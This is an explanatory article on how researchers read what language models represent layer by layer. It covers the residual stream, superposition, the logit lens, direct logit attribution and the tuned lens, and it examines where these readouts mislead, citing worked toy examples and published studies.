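# Layer-by-layer visualisation of what language models represent, and whether it can be trusted

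## What a language model holds at each layer

Layer-by-layer visualisation is a family of methods for looking inside a language model while it runs. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It does this in stages called layers, usually several dozen, and each layer produces long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. The methods turn those numbers into words, sentences or pictures. They are part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model through its internal computations rather than only its inputs and outputs.

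People are interested in layer-by-layer visualisations partly out of curiosity about how a model gets from a question to an answer, and partly as a way to inspect the model. The intermediate layers might show signs of a fact that developers tried to erase, or a habit they tried to train away, even when the output doesn't. How far anyone can trust this kind of inspection depends on what the numbers in the visualisation are, so it helps to follow one prompt through the model.

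### One prompt, from text to prediction

The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets newcomers look inside a running model. The model first splits the text into tokens from its fixed vocabulary, which includes common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's openly available models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

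A lookup table called the embedding matrix then supplies a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. Much of this work began on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 1,600 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "city" is the same in every sentence, apart from a term that marks the word's position.

Next come the layers, 48 of them in that GPT-2 and 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. Each has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, always earlier ones and never later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vectors it receives; it computes an update and adds it. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then

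h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call the running vector at one token position the residual stream, and its value at one particular layer an activation. Because every step is an addition, an activation at layer 20 equals the original embedding plus everything that forty separate parts (twenty of attention, twenty MLPs) have added since. A later layer can get rid of something only by adding its opposite. The activation also has the same length at every layer, which is why it is tempting to read layer 20 with a tool made for layer 48, though equal length does not guarantee that the numbers mean the same thing in both places.

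After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, so the product is one score, or logit, per token:

z = W_U · norm(h)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A token whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. At the last position of the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" has the highest score. The model makes the same calculation at every other position, so it also predicts what follows "The" and what follows "is". When Lincroft and colleagues tried an early tutorial on philosophy graduate students, this surprised the students, who were used to a chatbot that gives one reply per turn. To produce longer text, the program appends the chosen token and runs the whole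 model again.

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the residual stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token in the first layers, and it holds a prediction of the next token in the last layers. The middle layers are harder to describe.

### Features, and how more of them fit than there are dimensions

An activation with 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Barez and colleagues explain that there is no reason to expect each number in the residual stream to stand for a particular concept, such as Italian cities, because no operation there treats the individual axes as special. The axes do matter inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but single units there (neurons) still often respond to several unrelated concepts.

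Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the space, each standing for one property or concept. If φ is the direction for "Italian city", the inner product φ·h measures how strongly the activation h points that way, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the output towards Italian cities. In the strong form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of features,

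h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

and every concept has its direction. The weaker form, that some concepts do, has good support: simple linear classifiers find many properties in activations, and researchers can steer a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. The strong form looks wrong, or at least incomplete, since some information sits in curved or multi-dimensional structures that no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues also put a condition on the word that is easy to miss. On their definition a feature must have a causal bearing on what the model does with the concept, so a direction that merely correlates with Italian cities would not qualify.

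A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for exactly 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit them in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. As a simple example of sharing dimensions, three arrows of length one, drawn from a point 120 degrees apart on a flat sheet of paper, can represent three features in two dimensions. If only the first feature is present, its inner product with the activation is 1 and those of the other two are −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative values gets the right answer. If two are present, each has an inner product of 0.5, which is weaker but still recognisable. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, so the scheme depends on few features being present at a time. Features interfere much less in high dimensions, because two directions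 picked at random among 1,600 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 0.025.

Superposition causes interference, so a measurement along one feature also picks up a little of all the others. A faint word far down a readout may be only interference. Superposition also remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to mixed concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that methods for extracting features return interpretable ones even where there is no superposition.

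### The grid of layers and positions

The standard picture of what a language model holds at each layer dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*. It is a grid with token positions along one axis and layers along the other, so each cell represents one activation. The cell shows the token that scores highest when the model's own output step is applied early, to that activation, a method known as the logit lens. The cell's colour represents one further number. Blog posts and papers differ in which axis they use for layers. In nostalgebraist's plots, the text runs along the bottom and the layers go up, while in PatchLens each row is a token position and the layers go from left to right.

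In an easy example from Northeastern University's *Week 1* interpretability course notes, successive cells at the last position of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" read "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet". Grids are usually messier than this. After "GPT-3, an aut", nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's earlier layers gave "oreceptor" before later ones gave "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token went from "million" to a comma without settling on the correct "billion".

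The top token alone is a thin summary of 50,257 scores. When Lincroft and colleagues ran "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 had "France" in first place, and only the full list showed "Paris" in third. Hence the colour, which can stand for several quantities. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary had four tokens:

| | Italy | Rome | Paris | the |
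|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Final layer | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Probability* is the entry for a token, such as 0.3 for "Rome" at the middle layer. *Rank* is the token's position when all tokens are sorted by probability, and "Rome" is second there. Rank shows that an answer is close to the top well before it becomes the top token, but it doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are. Its meaning also depends on which token is tracked. nostalgebraist's rank plots track the model's final choice, whether or not it is correct. Gurnee and colleagues let the user pin any token and colour the whole grid by its rank.

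*Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are, whatever the tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.28 at the middle layer and 0.94 at the final layer. The maximum is 1.39 for four tokens, when all are equally likely, and about 10.8 for GPT-2's full vocabulary. Low entropy means that the probability is concentrated on a few tokens, which can be the wrong ones.

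*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two whole distributions, usually the final one P with that of a middle layer Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

The divergence is zero when the two rows are identical, and 0.39 in the example. Swapping the rows gives 0.44, so the divergence is not symmetric and does not behave like a distance. This misled nostalgebraist, who coloured the grid by divergence from the final output, saw a huge jump after the first layer and then a smooth approach, and concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. Commenters suggested measuring from the input instead, and the same activations then showed a much smaller jump. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000, so it had not disappeared.

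Colour scales can mislead readers in a similar way, though less seriously. The divergence plots stop getting darker at 30, so values far above 30 look the same as 30. The scale stops at 100 in one set of rank plots and at 1,000 in another. In the tutorial by Lincroft and colleagues, ten of the thirteen students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and several could not connect the picture to the residual stream.

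### Decodable, represented, used

The "horn" in the Miles Davis grid could mean that one can recover "horn" from the activation, that the activation represents a horn within the model, or that the model uses the idea of a horn to reach "trumpet". People easily jump from the first interpretation to the last, but the evidence for them is quite different.

The weakest claim about a layer is that a property is decodable from it, meaning that some procedure recovers the property from the activations more often than chance would. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) treat this as the most permissive of three notions of representation, under which a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A readout supports a claim of decodability only if it gets the property right on text that wasn't used to build it. If the method involves training, it must also beat the same method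 trained on random labels. Even then, a sufficiently powerful decoder may be computing the property itself. For example, the signals that leave the eye contain the identity of the object in view, since the brain works it out from them, but Baker and colleagues note that the signals need a good deal of further processing before a simple linear rule could read it off.

Representing something takes more than carrying information about it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it, because anyone can count them but nothing in the tree keeps them as a record. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a stone in the sun with a thermometer. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of doing so. The paper concludes from this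 that a representation can be false, whereas information in this sense cannot. A thermometer, for example, can give the wrong temperature.

So a readout is valid as a claim of representation only if it names what the state stands for, rather than something correlated with it. "Horn" might fail this test, since the activation may stand for Miles Davis's instrument, with "horn" merely the vocabulary item whose row in W_U lies nearest. If the activation does represent "horn", the same direction should appear wherever horns are at issue and be absent where only jazz is, in a form that later layers could use. It should also follow the model's mistakes, so that a model which takes a flautist for a trumpeter still shows "horn". High accuracy is not enough to show this, because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses, many classifiers can predict a concept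 equally well while relying on different directions.

The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) discusses attempts to read the direction of a moving image from brain scans. Decoders do better on the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half the neurons are sensitive to motion, than on MT+, where most cells encode its direction. This is probably because the decoders exploit a bias in how the early visual areas respond. A map of where motion is easiest to decode would therefore highlight the primary visual cortex instead of MT+.

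A thermometer in a house whose heating runs on a timer represents the temperature quite accurately, but the boiler doesn't use the reading. A language model may likewise represent something without using it. A readout is valid as a claim about what the model uses only if changing what it reports, and nothing else, changes the output in the way the content would predict. Testing this requires an intervention, an edit to the activation during the run. If deleting "horn" makes no difference, the model may have a second copy elsewhere. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that if the deletion does make a difference, this shows that the state matters but not yet what job it does.

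Some researchers don't separate representation from use. Ritchie and colleagues build a functional role into their definition of a representation, and the philosopher Harding (2023) requires that a system use the information for the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the judgement to a task makes it less general. That objection seems right here, because a model may use a state on one kind of prompt and not on another, and it would be odd to say that the state lost its meaning in between. Separating representation from use matters particularly for erased knowledge, because a model that no longer uses a fact in its answers may still represent it.

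A model can also rely on information that classifiers barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model trained to count objects. In the final layer, classifiers accurately recovered the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations for others no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, classifiers found little trace of the count at the same positions, yet swapping the activations could flip the answer. A cell that shows nothing relevant is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on nothing there.

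## The logit lens: reading a middle layer with the output matrix

The simplest way to fill a cell of the grid is nostalgebraist's logit lens, which needs no training. It applies the model's own output step (normalisation, unembedding matrix, softmax) to an activation h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Lincroft and colleagues explain the result to newcomers as the prediction the model would make if it had to stop at that layer. This is a reasonable first intuition, but the model was not trained to stop there, and later layers may replace the top-ranked token.

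### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so that matrix can decode the first vector into roughly the input token and the last vector into the prediction. nostalgebraist tried using it to decode the vectors in between, with a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input.

The logit lens mostly gave sensible words. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, such as "Garland". Next came shallow predictions, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, though some positions skipped a stage. The candidates after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually near the top, and the remaining layers mostly reordered the leading candidates. nostalgebraist took this as a sign that the model forms a rough prediction early and refines it in later layers.

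nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the later ones to gradually come to resemble the output. Instead, the input token dropped sharply in the lens's output after a single layer, even allowing for the misleading choice of divergence measure. One commenter found this unsurprising, because a word's embedding supports only a guess based on that word, whereas the first layer can draw on hundreds of words of context.

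The other puzzle was how GPT-2 copies words. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", it correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly at that position until the very last layers, even though the phrase had appeared earlier in the text. At the position of the first "plasma", the input word ranked very high through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that the model preserves rare words to keep them available at later positions, but then couldn't explain why "G" and "PT" faded. Whatever the mechanism, a word can be missing from one cell while still being available to the model at another position.

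### Why the output matrix works in the middle at all

A model could carry out the same computation as GPT-2 in a way that makes the lens fail completely, for example by rotating its coordinates at every layer and undoing the rotations at the end. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. First, each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer learns to change them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a single large one. A change of size 1 in one layer adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, but ten changes of size 0.1 add only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

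Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write down what the lens leaves out. If F stands for the update that one layer adds, the model's real output scores are

z = W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_ℓ₊₁ + … + F_L)

and the logit lens sets all of these later updates to zero. It is therefore accurate where the remaining updates are small, or where they mostly strengthen the tokens already in front.

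Some evidence suggests that updates do behave like this. In Pythia 6.9B, an openly available model from EleutherAI, Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update with the direction that would most quickly reduce the prediction error. At every layer, the two agreed at least slightly in 95% or more of cases. The agreement was weak (a cosine of at most 0.05) but far greater than between random vectors with the same number of dimensions. Deleting any one layer except the first barely harmed the model's predictions, but the lens makes a more drastic change by deleting all the later layers together.

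None of this explains why directions in the middle layers should line up with words. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* offers a hypothesis. Many parts of a model need to write or read a concept such as "basketball", so it is efficient for them to share a direction. In some contexts, all the model has left to do with the concept is output the word, and this would pull the shared direction towards the row for "basketball" in W_U.

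### A model that swaps its coordinates

Even if coordinates tend to stay put, they can drift from layer to layer, and two dimensions are enough to show what happens to the lens when they do. Suppose that h = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Row of W_U | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 2 | 51% |
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 31% |
| Mars | (0, 1) | 1 | 19% |

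(The example leaves out normalisation because GPT-2's version would turn almost every two-dimensional vector into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1).)

The lens gives "red". But if the later layers of this model always swap the two coordinates, the final vector is (1, 2), so "Mars" gets 51% and "red" only 19%. In that case the first coordinate already stands for "Mars" at the middle layer, so the model represents "Mars" there and the lens reading is wrong. In the equation above, the later layers add (−1, 1), which the lens replaces with zero.

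The error can't be detected from the readout alone, because its probabilities are the same three numbers as the true output's in a different order, so the entropy is the same too. Someone who saw "red" in the middle and "Mars" at the end would naturally conclude that the model had revised its answer. On a single prompt that could be right, because a model that keeps its coordinates and changes from red to Mars adds the same (−1, 1). Telling the two cases apart requires checking many prompts to see whether the swap occurs in all of them or only where there is something to revise.

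### Choices that change the picture

People who use the logit lens don't all compute the same thing. Barez and colleagues write it without any normalisation, as W_U · h_ℓ, whereas Belrose and colleagues include the whole final step. In GPT-2 that step is LayerNorm:

norm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in h. γ is a learned list of multipliers, one per coordinate, and β is a learned vector that is the same for every activation. The original plots by nostalgebraist use a third version, with the rescaling but without γ and β.

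Without the division by σ, longer activations make the predictions look more confident. Doubling the toy activation to (4, 2) raises the probability of "red" from 51% to 67%, although the activation's direction hasn't changed. Dividing by σ doesn't change how the tokens rank, but γ and β each can.

The logit lens can give different results for the whole residual stream and for what a single attention or MLP block has just added. Suppose one block adds (−0.4, 0.4) to the toy activation. Decoded on its own, this update favours "Mars", but the stream is now (1.6, 1.4), which the lens still decodes as "red". Both readouts are correct, because the first shows what the block promotes and the second shows the running total.

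Taken to its conclusion, decoding by parts gives direct logit attribution, which divides a token's final score among the components that wrote to the stream. If c is one component's output, its share is

DLA(c) = W_U · norm*(c)

where norm* uses the scale σ recorded on the full run. In the toy example the later layers contribute −1 to "red", +1 to "Mars" and nothing to "the". The shares add up neatly because σ stays fixed, but in a real model removing a component would change σ too. The exact direct effect compares the final stream r with and without the component:

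DE(c) = W_U · norm(r) − W_U · norm(r − c)

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) computed both quantities for every attention head in the smallest GPT-2 (a head is one of the units that work in parallel within an attention block). Measured on the score of the correct next token, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the attribution differed from the exact effect by an average of 49% of the effect's size. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work with a constant in place of σ, the error was zero. A copy with the same amount of fine-tuning but its normalisation intact had an error of 58%, so the improvement came from removing the normalisation.

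Even the exact direct effect can mislead, because a later component may erase what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector to the stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together cancel about 91% of it by writing in the opposite direction. When the researchers prevented those six from reading the first head's output, most of the erasure stopped, so the later heads were responding to that output.

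For example, on the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution gave the first-layer head substantial credit for the answer "bottom". Janiak and colleagues then fed that head 300 random pieces of unrelated text, and the credit hardly changed, so it evidently did not reflect anything the head computed from the prompt. Other heads with high credit lost it under the same test, as they should if their credit depended on the prompt.

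This is only one head in one small model, but it is a real example of something nostalgebraist had guessed at in the comments on the 2020 post. A model might use the directions of tokens that are almost impossible in context as working space, then subtract them before the end. A lens applied to the whole stream before the subtraction would show this temporary content as words.

### Early layers, and models other than GPT-2

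GPT-2 turned out to suit the logit lens unusually well. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that the method got little useful out of GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's open models in the style of GPT-3, and tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens:

lens⁺(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)))

This helped only in part. When Belrose and colleagues ran the extended version on a passage from a scientific abstract, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT, the plain lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. A cell can therefore show a guess about the next word in one model and the current word in another.

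Belrose and colleagues also measured how far the lens favours particular tokens regardless of the text. They averaged its probabilities for each token over a large sample, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically understated the average probability of the tokens the model predicts by a factor of 16 to 32. By comparison, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

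Such a large bias makes it hard to treat a column of the grid as a record of changing beliefs. A rational person's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that others can predict in advance, but the readout does, because the same bias has to disappear across the layers on every text. Part of the change from layer to layer therefore comes from the lens.

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two sources. First, the logit lens replaces later updates with zero, which is arbitrary because those updates do not average to zero. Second, the coordinates drift between layers. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation among the numbers in an activation becomes less similar the further apart two layers are, and it often changes sharply at the last layer. A few coordinates with extremely high variance, unevenly spread across the layers, worsen the problem. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, described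 in the next two sections, correct for drift in different ways.

The logit lens also gives noisy results in the early layers of newer and larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt that requires getting from "Mars" to "red". On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the logit lens shows both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens a very useful tool in practice, and it agrees closely with their Jacobian lens in the last several layers.

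### The pull of frequent words

The vector β in LayerNorm also biases the scores. Because it is the same for every activation, it adds a constant to each token's score, equal to the inner product of β with that token's row in W_U. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in the smallest GPT-2 these constants tend to be higher for more common tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Removing β moved the model's average prediction further from the word frequencies of its training text, raising the KL divergence from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, the divergence rose only to 0.17.

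This matters for the lens because the preference for common words may not come from the activation. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, Kobayashi and colleagues found that activations just before the addition of β were almost perpendicular to it, so the output step itself supplied the frequency information.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small experiment by a self-described beginner, suggests how much this can make a readout look better than it is. On 60 prompts, the logit lens at the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 gave the model's eventual choice a median rank of 43 out of 50,257. Without the constant from β, the median rank worsened to 910. Running the lens on a vector of zeros shows the constant's effect directly, since it returns the ranking that β produces alone.

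Noise in early layers can also consist of rare words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the logit lens's top predictions in early layers. This is probably because such tokens make up most of the vocabulary (98% of it in GPT-2), so when the lens fails to decode an activation, its top prediction will usually be one of them. A rare word in an early layer is therefore no better evidence of hidden content than a common token such as a comma.

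### Ideas without a token, and words for later

Since W_U has one row per token, the lens can show only single tokens. No cell in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's grid can show "Colosseum", which takes more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "prompt injection" (hiding instructions to a model in text it has to read) can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. Many models have a separate token for each digit, so the lens can't show "22" in one cell, but *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* remarks that a model that reaches twenty-two halfway through a sum may well have a direction for it.

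Even a good list of words doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs, or from counting eight spiders. A token's score also depends on the length of its row in the output matrix, so doubling that length doubles the score for the same activation. The review suggests that slightly longer rows for English words may help explain why they appear when a model is working in another language.

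The output matrix is used to predict the *next* token, but much of what a model computes helps predict later tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, at the token "Jordan", before it has processed "plays the sport of". Neither "basketball" nor "Chicago" is likely to come straight after "Jordan". The logit lens may still show "basketball" there if the model uses the same direction to retrieve the word as to predict it, but the two directions may differ.

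The logit lens gives mixed results. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at a position where the next token was part of "crookedly". But its output was mostly noise for a protein given only as a string of letters and for a face drawn in keyboard characters, at layers where the Jacobian lens gave relevant words.

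## Lenses trained to match the model's final prediction

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which uses training to correct the logit lens's two faults, the missing later updates and the drift in coordinates. It keeps the model's own output step but first passes the activation through a map fitted separately for each layer ℓ:

tuned(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. The matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those that the output step expects. (A matrix plus a constant is called an affine map.) If A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. For the toy model that always swaps its two coordinates, the right choice is b = 0 and

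A = [0 1; 1 0]

which turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). The lens then gives "Mars" 51%, exactly as the final layer does.

### Fitting the maps

The language model stays frozen while the maps are trained. For each layer, training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, averaged over a large sample of text:

loss_ℓ = average of KL(final ‖ tuned(h_ℓ))

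These lenses are trained to match the model's final prediction, whether or not it is correct. Training them on the words that actually came next would push them to learn facts about the text that the model had missed.

Belrose and colleagues fitted lenses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. Where possible, they used text held out from each model's original training data. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public held-out set, so for these they used part of the Pile, a large open collection of text. Each map starts as the identity and is trained for 250 updates of 2¹⁸ tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

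Keeping W_U makes the maps fairly small. In the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has 1,600 × 1,600 = 2.6 million numbers, whereas each layer's own output matrix would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices also took much longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

### How much better it predicts

On 16.4 million tokens of separate text, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens in every family of models, and its bias towards particular tokens was much smaller. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer model, showing how often each lens's top token was the word that really came next:

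| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The gain is largest in the middle layers, at about eight percentage points, and disappears at the last layer, where there is nothing left to correct.

A map fitted to one layer usually works almost as well on its neighbours. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that using another layer's map reduced performance more when the two layers' patterns of variation were less similar (the rank correlation between the loss in performance and similarity was −0.78). One would expect this if the maps were correcting for gradual drift.

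The maps also work on fine-tuned copies of a model. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chatbot made from Meta's LLaMA 13B. On a set of conversations published by Anthropic, a lens trained on LLaMA worked as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna. On more general text, it did worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Researchers can therefore use the same lens to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which avoids differences caused by training two lenses.

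### Predicting a later layer or a later word

Other trained lenses use different targets. *Jump to Conclusions* (Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression to predict a later layer's activation from an earlier layer's. Applying the output step to the predicted activation then gives a ranking of tokens. Squared-error regression penalises errors in every coordinate according to their size, even in coordinates that hardly affect the next word, whereas the tuned lens's loss depends only on the output probabilities.

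*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a single activation predicts tokens beyond the next one. This could reveal words the model has retrieved for later use, such as "basketball" when it processes "Jordan", which the logit lens may miss. But a trained predictor can also learn which words usually follow each other. If it predicts "City" from an activation at "New", the model may have already planned the phrase "New York City", or the predictor may have learned that "York City" often follows "New". To tell which, one would need to compare it with a predictor given only the current token.

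All these methods are trained on something the model produces after the activation being read. A good score therefore shows that the activation helps predict the later result, but not that the result is already present in the activation.

### A constant does the early work

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a tuned lens with the logit lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the two lenses associate each token with nearly the same direction (a cosine of about 0.9), but their readouts rarely agree. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_ℓ from the tuned lens, the divergence between the readouts fell almost to zero. In these layers, then, A_ℓ is effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage comes from b_ℓ, a vector that is the same for every text.

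Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens does not use the input. This is right about the advantage but slightly overstated for the whole readout, because the activation still contributes to the scores through A_ℓ.

It is easy to see why training might produce this result. Suppose that the activations at some layer gave the lens no usable information, so that it had to return one fixed distribution q for every text. If p is the model's final distribution on a particular text and p̄ is the average of p over all texts, then

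average KL(p ‖ q) = average KL(p ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero when q = p̄. The best fixed answer is therefore the model's average prediction, with words such as "the" and "of" near the top. The logit lens produces fragments in the same situation. The tuned lens's words look much more sensible but convey no more about the text.

A_ℓ may be close to the identity because no linear map does much better, or because the standard recipe starts training at the identity and A_ℓ moved little from there. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to small models. A lens that always gave the same top token would be right at most as often as that token occurs. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that "the" makes up 4–5% of its English text. If the text in *Darkness Visible* is similar, always predicting one token could account for the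 3.5% at the embedding but not for the 9.0% after the first layer. The input must then contribute something after that layer, though perhaps only through what the logit lens already decodes.

### Do models guess common words first?

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses the tuned lens to argue that language models guess first and then refine. The paper examines the largest GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the final layer. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions. The paper interprets the early predictions as guesses that favour words common in all text, because little context is available yet.

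Common words are the best guess when nothing else is known, and this applies to the lens as much as to the model. When an activation is uninformative, the lens minimises its training loss by predicting common words. The common words might therefore come from b_ℓ, which is part of the lens, not the model.

The paper does consider whether its lens favours common words, and offers several checks:

- In Pythia 6.9B, the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token at an early layer closely matches the model's final average. The logit lens gives common tokens far too little. But the best constant is the model's average prediction, so a lens that ignored every activation would pass this test almost perfectly.
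- The training loss is the same at every layer, yet common tokens dominate only in the early ones. This doesn't rule out the constant either, because b_ℓ has to stand in for many more missing updates at layer 1 than near the end.
- In a retrained lens for Pythia 6.9B, the contribution of "the" to the loss was cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

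The retraining is the most informative of these checks, since it makes it less likely that "the" ranks where it does simply because of its own weight in the loss. But other common words still shaped b_ℓ. The vector has only a few thousand numbers for a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so it can't set each token's score independently, and training it to raise the scores of "a" and "of" may also raise the score of "the".

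None of the checks removes b_ℓ, so they don't answer the objection. A more direct test would be to run the lens on b_ℓ alone or on activations from unrelated passages. If the same common words still ranked highest, they would be poor evidence about the passage. The early readouts support the conclusion that these activations give a linear map little help in predicting the next word, but they don't show that "the" is one of the model's candidate answers.

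The paper has better evidence for the tuned lens in the middle layers. In one experiment, the model answers a multiple-choice question while an activation from a sentiment question replaces its own at one layer. The model still answers with a letter if the replacement is at an early layer, but answers "positive" or "negative" if it is at a late one. In three of the four models, the switch occurs at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranks all the permitted answers at the top. The two layers don't match in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which isn't one of the options, ranks highly. The replacement experiment doesn't use the lens, so it is a fair test of when the lens finds the set of possible answers, but it doesn't test the early guesses.

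### Giving the answer too soon

In the middle layers, the tuned lens can also be wrong by ranking words that the model might output above the intermediate words that lead to them. On the prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes from "Mars" to "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while the logit lens put "Mars" at the top first. For the protein given as a string of letters, the tuned lens showed the next letter, and for the face drawn in keyboard characters it showed whitespace. "Mars" and some other intermediate words did appear in the tuned lens's lists, but lower down.

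Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem and were comparing the tuned lens with their own method. But the tuned lens also came last of the three lenses on larger sets of prompts with known intermediate words, which the next section describes. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because the same tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the other two at every depth.

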